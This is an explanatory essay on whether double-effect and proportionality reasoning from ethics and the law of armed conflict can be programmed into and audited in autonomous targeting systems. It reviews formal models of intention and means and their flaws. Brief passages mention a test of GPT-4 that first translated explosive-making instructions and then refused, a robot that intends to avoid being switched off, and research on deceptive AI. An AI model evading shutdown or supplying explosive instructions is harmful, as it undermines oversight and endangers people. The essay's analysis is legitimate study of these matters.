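# Can Double-Effect and Proportionality Reasoning Be Implemented and Audited in Autonomous Targeting?

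## What double effect and the law of armed conflict require of an attacker

According to the moral principle of double effect, a person with a proportionate reason may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of bringing about a good result, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. Writers on the ethics of war use this principle to explain how an attack that kills civilians can be permissible when an attack on civilians is not. The law of armed conflict contains similar but not identical rules. Philosophers and lawyers developed the principle and the rules with human attackers in mind. Weapons that choose their own targets, and software that recommends targets to people, raise the questions of whether a machine can reason this way and whether anyone can check that it did.

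Suppose a rocket launcher is parked beside an inhabited apartment block. Its crew has been firing on a town and will probably fire again. A bomb big enough to destroy the launcher will also bring down part of the building and kill some of the people inside. One commander knows this and orders the strike to stop the rockets. Another bombs the apartment block itself because he thinks that killing families will break the enemy's morale. Philosophers call them the tactical bomber and the terror bomber. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the two are equally certain to cause the same number of civilian deaths. Most people who consider the example still judge that the tactical bomber may go ahead and the terror bomber may not, so the number of deaths cannot explain their judgement.

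### The conditions of double effect

The principle goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an assailant in self-defence if the defender does not intend the killing. Aquinas added that using more violence than the defence needs is unlawful, because the act is then out of proportion to its end.

Later Catholic writers turned this into a list. The theologian Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them at once:

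1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent produces the good one. This is the means test.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The condition on the act itself cannot always distinguish the tactical commander from the terror commander. Destroying an enemy rocket launcher is an ordinary act of war, so the tactical commander meets the condition. Bombing people's homes is not, so the terror commander seems to fail it whatever his intention. But Harry Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, imagines a terror bomber who picks the same military target as his counterpart, and picks it because civilians live around it. The two attacks are then materially identical. If the terror commander moves his aim point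 a few metres, from the block to the launcher, he too is attacking a military object, and only the remaining conditions can distinguish him from the tactical commander.

The condition on intention directly distinguishes the two commanders. The tactical commander wants to destroy the launcher, and although she expects the deaths and may dread them, her plan doesn't depend on them, whereas the terror commander's plan does.

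The terror commander may protest that he bears the residents no malice and wants only an early peace. That aim does not excuse him, because the means test rules out pursuing a good result through their deaths. Suppose that, unknown to either commander, every resident has gone away for the night. The tactical commander still destroys the launcher, which is all she wanted. The terror commander destroys an empty building, but his plan fails because it needed the residents to die.

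The tactical commander may fail the condition of proportionate reason. Stopping a launcher that is minutes from firing on a crowded town is a weighty reason to accept some deaths, but destroying one with a broken axle and no rockets left is hardly a reason at all. The size of the harm also isn't the only consideration. Peter Cataldo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, reports that the Catholic tradition also considers how certain the bad effect is, how closely it follows from the act, how far it depends on the act, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. Applying the moral condition therefore already requires a forecast. The terror commander might meet this condition if a collapse in morale would shorten the war and save more people than the bomb killed, but his attack would still be impermissible under double effect because it fails the means test.

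People sometimes treat "we did not intend it" as though it settled the matter. It does not, on any serious version of the principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine cannot excuse the death by saying that it was merely foreseen. Gould adds that even a permissible strike leaves the attacker responsible for the people it kills, and that permissible injuries may still call for reparation. (Some philosophers deny that intention bears on permissibility in the first place.)

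### Double intention

An attacker could meet all four conditions without doing anything to help the people in the building. The political theorist Michael Walzer thought this made double effect too easy to satisfy. He uses the example of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose unit was clearing cellars in a French village. The prudent method was to throw bombs in first and look afterwards. Richards knew that some cellars held civilians, so he and another man shouted down before throwing. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been hiding below, too frightened to answer.

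Richards would have met the traditional conditions even if he had thrown his bombs without shouting first. The cellars were a legitimate target, civilian deaths would not have served his purpose, and the balance of harm and gain over the whole village might have been acceptable. He shouted even though German soldiers could have come out firing, and Walzer held that decent soldiering required him to take that risk. Walzer therefore demanded a double intention. The attacker must intend to hit only the military target, and must also intend to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians, accepting risks and losses to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument convincing and suggests adding the duty to minimise harm to the principle as a further condition.

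Walzer gave no formula for how much risk attackers must accept to protect civilians. He put the limit roughly where further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or bring losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, which made their bombing more accurate but put them in more danger. The Free French did not send saboteurs on foot instead, although that would have endangered fewer civilians, because such raids had little chance of succeeding repeatedly.

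The commander facing the launcher might have to wait until it drives away from the block, at the risk of another salvo on the town, or use a smaller warhead that may fail to destroy it. Flying low in an uncrewed aircraft puts no crew at risk, only the machine, so refusing to do it is harder to excuse.

Walzer kept this duty separate from proportionality, and the distinction matters when writing the two as rules. Civilian losses may be too great for the target even when the attacker takes every possible care, or they may seem proportionate when a little more effort could have avoided them.

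### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Walzer set out his view in *Just and Unjust Wars*, published in 1977, the year of Additional Protocol I, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This treaty supplements the Geneva Conventions, the main body of law protecting the victims of war, and contains the fullest written rules on choosing and attacking targets. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules protecting civilians from the effects of fighting are mostly very similar in wars between states and in civil wars.

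The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The launcher clearly qualifies, but the apartment block does not unless the enemy is using it to fight. If the attacker is in doubt about whether the enemy is doing so, it must presume that the enemy is not.

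Article 51 then says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and separately prohibits violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among them. The terror commander violates both rules and cannot plead military necessity. *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, rejected such an exception because the treaty does not mention one.

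The tactical commander must apply a different rule, the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b). It classes an attack as indiscriminate, and so prohibits it, if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, alone or together, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the civilian harm and the military advantage are predictions, and the treaty does not define "excessive".

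Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and they must not launch an attack that would break the proportionality rule. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. The attacker must give effective advance warning when civilians may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

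Before striking the launcher, the attacker has to consider whether it is real or a decoy, whether a smaller bomb would be enough, and whether attacking from the other side would direct the blast away from the building. The attacker also has to consider whether someone can telephone a warning to the residents without prompting the crew to drive off, and whether the same unit has a second launcher in a field that could be hit instead. According to the ICRC, people still disagree about which precautions count as "feasible", and the answer depends partly on the target's importance and urgency.

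The philosophers' standard example, the tactical bomber, leaves out most of these requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the bomber never warns anybody, and concludes that double effect, even with proportionality included, is not sufficient to make such a bombing permissible. The law also requires more than proportionality. According to the ICRC, incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

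The enemy who parked beside people's homes also has duties. A party to a conflict must, to the maximum extent feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and it must not use civilians as a shield. But the ICTY held that a defender's failure to meet these duties does not release the attacker from distinction or proportionality.

### What the attacker could have expected

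The proportionality rule weighs the civilian harm and military advantage that can be expected at the moment of decision. If the commander has good grounds for thinking that the residents have left, but a family has returned overnight, their deaths do not by themselves make her attack disproportionate. If she has every reason to expect many civilian deaths for a trivial gain and attacks anyway, she has launched a prohibited attack even if the bomb is a dud. The death toll gives an investigator some evidence of how accurate the forecast was, but it is not enough to determine whether the attack broke the rule.

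The attacker's forecast must be judged by an objective standard, because a careless attacker expects little harm. The judges in *Galić* asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually speak of the reasonable commander, meaning they ask what a reasonable person in the commander's position would have decided with the same information. The commander is responsible for failing to look at surveillance footage she had, but not for facts that nobody could have known.

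One incident from the trial illustrates the test. On 1 June 1993 residents of Dobrinja, a district of Sarajevo, held a football tournament in a parking lot with apartment buildings on three sides and a hill on the fourth. About 200 people were watching when two shells landed, killing more than 10 people and injuring roughly 100. The crowd included a significant number of Bosnian government soldiers, and there was no evidence that the Bosnian Serb forces who fired the shells knew of the match.

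The majority of the judges could condemn the shelling without finding out what the gunners had in mind, because it was unlawful under both possibilities they considered. One was that the gunners had fired into a residential area at random, without trying to verify a target. The other was that they had known about the match and meant to hit the soldiers. That was still unlawful, because anyone would expect an attack on such a crowd, with many children in it, to cause excessive civilian harm.

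### Where the moral and legal tests part

The two sets of requirements overlap enough that it is easy to take one for the other.

| Point of comparison | Double effect, with double intention | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on purpose | The agent may not intend it, as an end or as a means | Attackers may not make civilians the object of attack (Articles 48 and 51) |
| Harm as a side effect | Needs a proportionate reason | Must not be excessive (Article 51(5)(b)) |
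| What can outweigh the harm | The good effect, which may include a shorter war | Only concrete and direct military advantage |
| Effort to reduce harm | The agent aims to reduce it and accepts costs | Attackers take all feasible precautions (Article 57) |
| Standpoint | What this agent intended and foresaw | What a reasonable commander would have expected and decided |

The last row causes the most trouble. Suppose a commander volunteers to destroy the launcher because he wants people in that block dead. He uses a small, accurate warhead, as a good officer would, and on the information he has, one death is likely and the launcher threatens hundreds of people. His strike is wrong under double effect because he intends the death, but it satisfies the proportionality rule because his motive changes neither the expected harm nor the anticipated advantage. A prosecutor could try to show that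 he made the residents the object of his attack, but the strike itself would look exactly like a lawful one.

Suppose a commander attacks a building that she sincerely believes is empty. She has not opened that morning's footage, which shows washing on the balconies and children in the yard. She neither intends nor foresees harm, so she satisfies the intention condition and the means test. She has still broken the proportionality rule if the deaths she should have expected, given the footage, were excessive.

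The law also considers the attacker's state of mind, but the mental element of the crime of attacking civilians is broader than intention in the double-effect sense. The ICTY held that an attacker acts "wilfully" if he is reckless about attacking civilians, but not if he is merely negligent. It applied this to a sniper who, from about 1,100 metres away, had killed a woman fetching water from a river. The judges reasoned that with good optics the sniper could have seen that she was a civilian, and that without them it was reckless to ignore the possibility. Recklessness is not enough for the crime of spreading terror, which requires proof that the accused specifically intended to cause terror.

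Courts can sometimes establish an attacker's aim without a confession. The *Galić* judges accepted that an apparently disproportionate attack may, depending on the other evidence, support the inference that civilians were its real object. A gross mismatch between harm and gain can therefore be evidence of purpose as well as a violation in itself.

### Two kinds of system and three questions

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the running case, it might be an armed drone that a crew sends to search a district for rocket launchers. The drone finds the launcher beside the apartment block and dives at it. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, or estimates harm, for a person who then decides. It might mark the launcher on a commander's screen and estimate how many people are in the building.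 People take part in both cases. With the autonomous weapon, someone chose the district, the hour and the type of target, possibly before the launcher had arrived and without knowing that it would be next to a building full of people.

Arguments about such systems often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Some requirements are easier than others to encode, that is, to write in a form that a machine can apply. A casualty cap is a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander may not strike or must ask a higher authority. Programmers can encode it in one line of code once somebody supplies the number and a way of estimating the deaths. Encoding "excessive" or "does not intend" takes much more work.

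Verifying compliance requires an audit, a check by someone other than the decision-maker, before or after use. Encoding a rule successfully does not guarantee that compliance can be verified, since a program can apply the casualty cap correctly to a wrong estimate and leave a record that shows no error. An audit can also succeed where no rule has been encoded, as it did for the shells that fell on the football match.

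Article 57 assigns the duties to verify the target, choose the means and refrain from excessive attacks to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It does not specify who must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A drone that breaks off its dive when children run into the yard could perhaps carry out that duty on a commander's behalf. Letting the drone decide whether destroying the launcher justifies killing the people in the building goes further, and a good test record would not by itself show that a commander may delegate that decision.

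## Writing the intention test as a program

If every resident of the apartment block is away for the night, the tactical commander's plan still works and the terror commander's fails. A program with a model of what each attack causes could make the same comparison by removing the residents from the model and checking whether the attack still achieved its purpose. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, built a program of this kind with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They wrote double effect as a set of logical formulas and used a theorem prover, software that searches for proofs, to check whether an action satisfied them.

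### The clauses

The program starts from a background list of formulas, Γ. These describe the situation, how things move, what kills people, and what the agent believes and ought to do. Facts that can change over time, such as "this resident is dead", are called fluents. A utility function gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good and negative for bad. An action complies with double effect if it meets the following clauses up to a chosen horizon, the last moment the program considers:

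- **F1.** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2.** Its net utility exceeds a positive threshold.
- **F3.** The agent intends at least one good effect (F3a) and no bad effect (F3b).
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

These are recognisably Mangan's four conditions in a different order. In the test cases, the programmers state that the agent ought to keep certain people alive, and a rule turns an obligation that the agent believes it has into an intention, so the program does not discover anybody's intentions. F3b requires only that the prover cannot derive a bad intention from the background, so a bad intention that nobody has written down passes the test.

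Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a system's utilities alone do not reveal its intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same utility function. Each must hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with double effect. A verifier therefore needs access to a system's intentions as well as its choices.

The informal version of the principle in the same paper also requires that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to cause the harm. The corresponding clause, F5, requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in circumstances that never arose, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it for future work. F5 matters for the commander who volunteers to destroy the launcher because he wants people in the block dead, since it would test whether he would have preferred the block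 to be empty. Without F5, the program can catch him only if somebody has recorded his hatred as an intention.

The formulas also leave out uncertainty. In them, a strike either kills the family on the second floor or does not, and there is no way to write that it has a one-in-three chance of killing them.

### The trolley simulations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first version, the agent can switch the trolley to a second track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent has no switch but can push the third person in front of the trolley, which will kill that person and stop the trolley. The utility function assigns −1 to a death and 0 to everything else, and the threshold is 0.5.

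| | Switching the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the background | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Complies | Fails F4 |

Checking F1 and F3 took another 0.57 seconds for both versions together. Only F4 distinguished them.

A few seconds would be fast enough for many targeting decisions, but this world has only three people, and the program has complete information about their positions and every consequence. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that no procedure can settle every question in a logic this expressive, so the prover may never finish on a harder problem. Engineers would have to decide what a weapon does when time runs out. If they treat a timeout as showing that no proof exists, a slow prover makes F3b easier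 to pass.

### The formulas as printed

Several of the printed formulas do not match their explanations. F1 has one negation too many, which is easy to correct. As printed, it requires that the background not prove that the action is *not* forbidden, so a clearly permitted action would fail.

F2 has a more serious problem. Written out in words, it is:

*For each moment after the action, up to the horizon, add the utilities of the fluents that the action starts and subtract the utilities of those that it ends. The total over all these moments must exceed the threshold.*

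Switching the trolley starts one death, with a utility of −1, and ends none, because the two people on the first track were alive all along. The formula therefore gives no credit for saving them, and switching should fail F2. With this utility function, only an action that ended a death could produce a positive total, so a drone program that copied both the function and the printed formula would reject every strike. The program presumably passed the trolley case because it compared the run with the action against the run without it, which gives two deaths avoided and one caused. The formula for F2 should be rewritten to make that comparison, and so should F3a, which looks for a good effect among the fluents that the action starts or ends.

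Even after that repair, summing over time causes a problem. A death counts as −1 at every moment, so its weight grows with the horizon. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. That is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more moments, but F2 can become easier to satisfy. Switching the trolley saves one life on balance, which scores 10 over ten moments and 100 over a hundred, so the score exceeds any threshold if the horizon is long enough.

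When the benefit is temporary, lengthening the horizon has the opposite effect. Suppose disabling the launcher is worth 3 an hour for the ten hours until the enemy replaces it, and the strike kills one resident, whose death counts as −1 an hour for the whole horizon. The total is 30 − 10 = 20 over ten hours, but 30 − 40 = −10 over forty. Whether the same strike passes therefore depends on the chosen horizon.

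F4 depends on a definition of "means". In the paper's explanation, a harm is a means to a good effect if the good effect no longer follows once the program removes the entities involved in the harm. The paper defines ⊗ as the set of formulas in Γ that do *not* mention those entities. These formulas should remain after the deletion, but the definition of a means uses Γ − ⊗, which removes them and keeps only the formulas that do mention the entities. The trolley results fit the explanation, so the examples below follow it. An auditor would still have to find out which version the engineers had implemented.

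### Deleting people from the model

The deletion test gives the expected verdicts on the two commanders. To check the tactical commander's strike, the program removes every formula that mentions the residents. The bomb still hits the launcher and the rockets still stop, so the deaths are a side effect. In the terror commander's case, the background includes a rule that the enemy will sue for peace if the residents die. When the program removes the formulas that mention the residents, the war continues, so the deaths are a means and the attack fails F4.

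The test fails when the harm and the military effect involve the same object. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede this with the example of hitting a window with a bat. If the program deletes the bat and the window, there can be no broken window.

In the running case, the launcher might be in a garage underneath the apartment block. One attacker fires a missile through the garage door, which destroys the launcher, and the building then collapses. Another brings the building down so that the rubble will crush the launcher. The collapse is a side effect in the first attack and a means in the second, but the program counts it as a means in both. It tests each attack by deleting every formula that mentions the building, which also removes the launcher's location. Without that location, the program can't derive that either attack would destroy the launcher. The definition also requires the means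 to come before the good effect, but this doesn't exclude the collapse in the first attack, because the launcher remains destroyed a minute after the building falls.

An engineer could cause the same error by naming things differently. If the formulas describe the dead as "residents of block 12" and the launcher as "beside block 12", deleting the residents' description also deletes the launcher's position. If the formulas gave the launcher's position as map coordinates instead, the strike would pass the test.

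Human shields create another difficulty. The background might include the fact that the launcher's crew parks beside occupied buildings to deter an attack. If the program removes the residents, the crew has no reason to park there, and the bomb falls on an empty street. The tactical commander's strike then fails F4, although the enemy put the residents in danger and she gains nothing from their deaths.

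The test can also err in the other direction, by classing a means as a side effect. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose AI that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. In one of their simulations, the AI lets police kill a gunman to save four officers. His death looks like a means, because killing him is how the police stop him. But the deletion test from 2017 would class it as a side effect, because the officers would have been safe if the gunman had never existed.

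### Deleting an effect instead

The garage problem arises because the program deletes too much. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) leaves the people and objects in place and deletes only the harmful effect. Its method applies to planning software, which finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. To test a finished plan, the method removes a harm from the effects of one or more actions and runs the plan again. If the plan no longer reaches its goal, the harm was a means.

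This distinguishes the two attacks on the garage. The missile through the door would destroy the launcher even if the building did not collapse, but the other attack would not, because it relies on rubble to crush the launcher.

A plan satisfies their version of double effect if it meets five conditions:

- No action in it is bad in itself.
- At least one of its goals is good.
- None of its goals is bad.
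- No harm is a means to a goal.
- The utilities of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

Diverting the trolley to save five people at the cost of one passes. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley fails, both because his death is a means of saving the five and because Lindner and colleagues classify pushing him as bad in itself.

Their utility function gives positive values to people who are alive, so it counts lives saved. But the last condition also counts people the plan never affected. Suppose a model of the launcher strike includes a thousand townspeople who are in no danger, each worth +1. The launcher has a broken axle and no rockets, and the strike kills five residents. The final state is still worth more than 990, so this pointless strike passes the condition. Comparing the final state with the outcome without the strike would correct the mistake.

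Checking the means condition can also take a long time. If two missiles would each have killed the residents, removing the deaths from the effects of one missile changes nothing, because the other still kills them. So the program may have to try every combination of actions that have the harmful effect, and thirty such actions give more than a billion combinations. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. The delay hardly matters for a single missile, but it could for a long plan involving many drones.

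### The problem of closeness

The terror commander could also argue that he needed the residents only to seem dead until the enemy surrendered. His plan, he could say, would have worked just as well if they had all stood up unharmed after the surrender. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used a bomber like this to argue that a terror bomber need not intend anyone's death.

Philippa Foot had raised a similar difficulty in 1967. A fat man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, trapping a party of cavers as the water rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might claim that they intend only to blow him out of the way and merely foresee his death. Foot thought this ridiculous, since being blown to pieces is too close to dying for anyone to intend one without the other. But it is hard to specify how close an effect must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too. The Stanford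 Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the criticisms of double effect as the problem of closeness.

A program that deletes individual effects is vulnerable to the terror commander's defence. Suppose the engineers represent "the residents are dead" and "the residents lie motionless in the rubble" as separate facts, and only the second leads to surrender. When the program deletes the deaths, the enemy still surrenders, so the commander passes the means test. He fails if the engineers use a single fact, "the residents lie dead in the rubble", because deleting that fact prevents the surrender.

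Lindner and colleagues use a single fact of this kind in their footbridge example, where the man is either on the bridge or "dead on track". If they had recorded his position and his death separately, his death would not count as a means, and only the rule against pushing would prohibit the plan. No such rule would prohibit the plan of a terror commander who has moved his aim point to the launcher, because attacking a launcher is not bad in itself.

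Warren Quinn responded to the closeness problem by replacing the question of whether the attacker intends the harm itself. He asked whether the attacker deliberately involves people in something that serves his purpose through their involvement, and harms them by doing so. Bennett's bomber does this even if he only needs the residents to look dead. He also fails Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, because deleting the residents removes the appearance of death along with the deaths. But their test is much broader than Quinn's proposal. The tactical commander also fails it when the enemy is using the residents as shields, although she does not involve them in anything for her own purposes.

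Designers therefore face a trade-off. A program that deletes whole people will sometimes reject attacks in which the deaths are a side effect, but one that deletes single facts can approve a terror attack because of how somebody divided up the facts.

### Intention as a reason for acting

A causal approach identifies an agent's reasons by testing whether it would still want to act if an outcome were guaranteed. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention this way. The agent has a causal model, probabilities for the things it is unsure about, and utilities, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The agent intends to affect an outcome if some alternative action would be at least as good once that outcome was fixed at the value its chosen action would have produced. Sometimes several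 outcomes have to be fixed together, but the set must contain no unnecessary ones.

We can score the two commanders' options with invented numbers. The military result, whether an end to the rockets or peace, adds 100. The residents' deaths subtract 50 and flying the mission subtracts 1, so each strike scores 49 and staying at base scores 0.

- If the launcher were destroyed anyway, staying at base would be worth 100 to the tactical commander. She would have no reason to fly, so she intends to destroy it.
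- If the residents were going to die anyway, staying at base would be worth −50 to her. She would still fly, so she does not intend their deaths.
- If the residents were going to die anyway, the terror commander would get his peace without flying. Staying at base would be worth 100 − 50 = 50, slightly more than the strike, so he does intend their deaths.

Because the definition uses expected utilities, it can handle the one-in-three chance that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formulas could not. But the result depends on which alternatives the program considers. A commander might use a large bomb because a small, accurate warhead costs more. If the only alternative considered is not attacking, the definition implies that she intends only to destroy the launcher. Adding the small warhead as an alternative shows that she also intends to save money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including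 the morally best option among the alternatives, which here would reveal her reason for endangering the residents.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also show that the closeness problem arises in their own system. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting and killing him, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him, but if it has only a variable for his death, the agent intends his death. They conclude that intention depends on the model, and they think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

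The terror commander can exploit the same choice. Suppose the model treats the residents' deaths and the appearance of death as separate, and peace depends only on the appearance. Deaths without the appearance would bring him no peace, so he would still want to fly, and the definition no longer implies that he intends the deaths. Engineers who choose the variables for a targeting system may therefore also be deciding which attacks pass the intention test. An auditor would have to examine the list of variables as well as the calculation.

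In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues correct a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gains utility whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with a video playing, which is the best outcome for the program, but the program can't influence whether it happens. The definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

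Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only when the agent's choice makes a difference to it. They prove that, in the agent's own model, its decision must be an actual cause of any outcome it intends. Their definition also covers means, so a robot that must avoid being switched off to fetch coffee intends to avoid it. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money does not intend to destroy his neighbour's car, even if he knows the fire will reach it. Double effect needs this distinction between means and side effects, but the definition leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects.

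They also give a version that an observer can apply without knowing the agent's utilities. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the agent behaves optimally under every change to its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or changed how the model balanced helpfulness against harm. It would therefore be naive to conclude from the refusal that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The same problem could arise with a targeting system, because an input which guarantees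 that the residents will die also reveals that the building is occupied.

Newer work applies such definitions to other kinds of system. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that use rewards to learn which actions to take, without learning a model of the consequences. It uses a legal definition in which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might cause it, and act because of that belief. An agent rewarded for destroying launchers might count as wanting to destroy them, but it is less clear whether it has any beliefs about what its actions will do. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture.

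### A drone that may not sacrifice itself

A means test also needs a list of the harms it covers. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, show how this can go wrong in a military case they devised. A drone is on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. It can instead carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

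Their model of double effect forbids the drone to save the civilians, because the loss of the drone is classed as a negative fact and is the means of stopping the missile. Walzer's double intention favors saving them, since he wanted attackers to accept losses for the sake of civilians, and here the loss is only a machine. The model also assumes that the drone never wishes for anything bad, so it does not test intention separately from means.

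Whether the drone may carry on depends on how the program compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm to the civilians is proportionate to protecting the factory but not to keeping the drone intact. They try two rules:

- Under the rule they call "EachForOne", every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit. Carrying on passes, because the factory's safety outweighs the harm to the civilians. But one large benefit could justify any number of separate harms in this way.
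- Under "OneForEach", every benefit must have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. Carrying on fails because the drone's survival is on the list of benefits. If protecting the factory were the only benefit, carrying on would pass, so an additional benefit can make an action impermissible.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes revised conditions that allow self-sacrifice. An agent may use a bad effect as a means if it knows that the effect will harm only the agent itself. This would let the drone block the missile, provided that this restriction applies only to the harm used as a means. If it applied to every bad effect, the danger to the factory would again rule out blocking the missile.

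The revision also changes the first two conditions so that the agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net utility is high enough. A system that wrongly believes a building is empty could therefore pass, just as the commander who ignored the morning's footage satisfied the intention condition. The paper's core requirements still do not cover uncertainty or counterfactual reasoning.

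Engineers can also give a language model the principle in ordinary English. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution, or set of written principles, for a "deontological agent". Its fifth article prohibits intending harm as a means or an end but potentially permits harm foreseen as a side effect. Using English avoids the errors in the formulas, but a model applying the article to Bennett's bomber would still have to decide whether he intends the residents' deaths.

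## Checking what a finished system is aiming at

Most of these tests start from written goals, utilities or intentions, but an auditor may receive a finished drone without them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore set a minimum for verification, which they call the gray box requirement. At any moment, the verifier must be able to establish what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. A complete black box fails this requirement because the verifier can see only its inputs and outputs. For example, footage of their two self-driving cars would not show which one had a preference for killing dogs.

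The requirement is reasonable for certifying a system, but outside testing can catch more than the requirement implies. For example, if a dog were sitting beside an empty road, only one of the cars would swerve towards it, so a test could distinguish them.

### Reading a goal or a plan

The easiest system to check is one that stores its goal explicitly. A planning program receives a goal, such as "launcher destroyed", and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it, so an auditor can read the goal directly. The same is true of agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that these agents' intentions are written in the code.

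The auditor also needs to know whether the plan uses a harm as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a rule for this: a harm is a means to a good effect if one action in the plan requires the harm and a later action produces the good effect. Taken literally, the rule makes mistakes in both directions:

- The terror commander's plan might be to bomb the apartment block and then demand surrender. The demand works only if the residents are dead, and the demand itself brings peace. No later action does, so the rule misses the means.
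- A drone might destroy the launcher, photograph the damaged building and fly home. Photographing the damage requires the damage, and flying home comes later, so the rule treats the damage as a means to the drone's safe return.

An auditor would do better to work backwards from the goal and trace which earlier effects each action actually needs.

Even a correct reading of the goal covers only the part of the system that uses it. A drone's planner may aim only at the launcher while a separate neural network, trained on past strikes, chooses the direction of attack. If that network has learned to favour directions that bring down the building, an auditor cannot find this out from the planner's goal.

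### Inspecting the reward

Many learning systems have no written goal. Engineers train them with a reward function that scores each outcome, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. An auditor who obtains the function learns what the engineers chose to measure.

A single score for a whole situation does not separate its good effects from its bad ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest dividing each situation into variables, such as whether the launcher works and whether the residents are alive, and scoring each one separately. They also suggest adding explicit goal states. These changes would help engineers designing a new system but do little for an auditor judging a finished one.

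An itemised reward still doesn't show what an agent intends. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think an agent's intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, but they don't specify how the two determine an intention.

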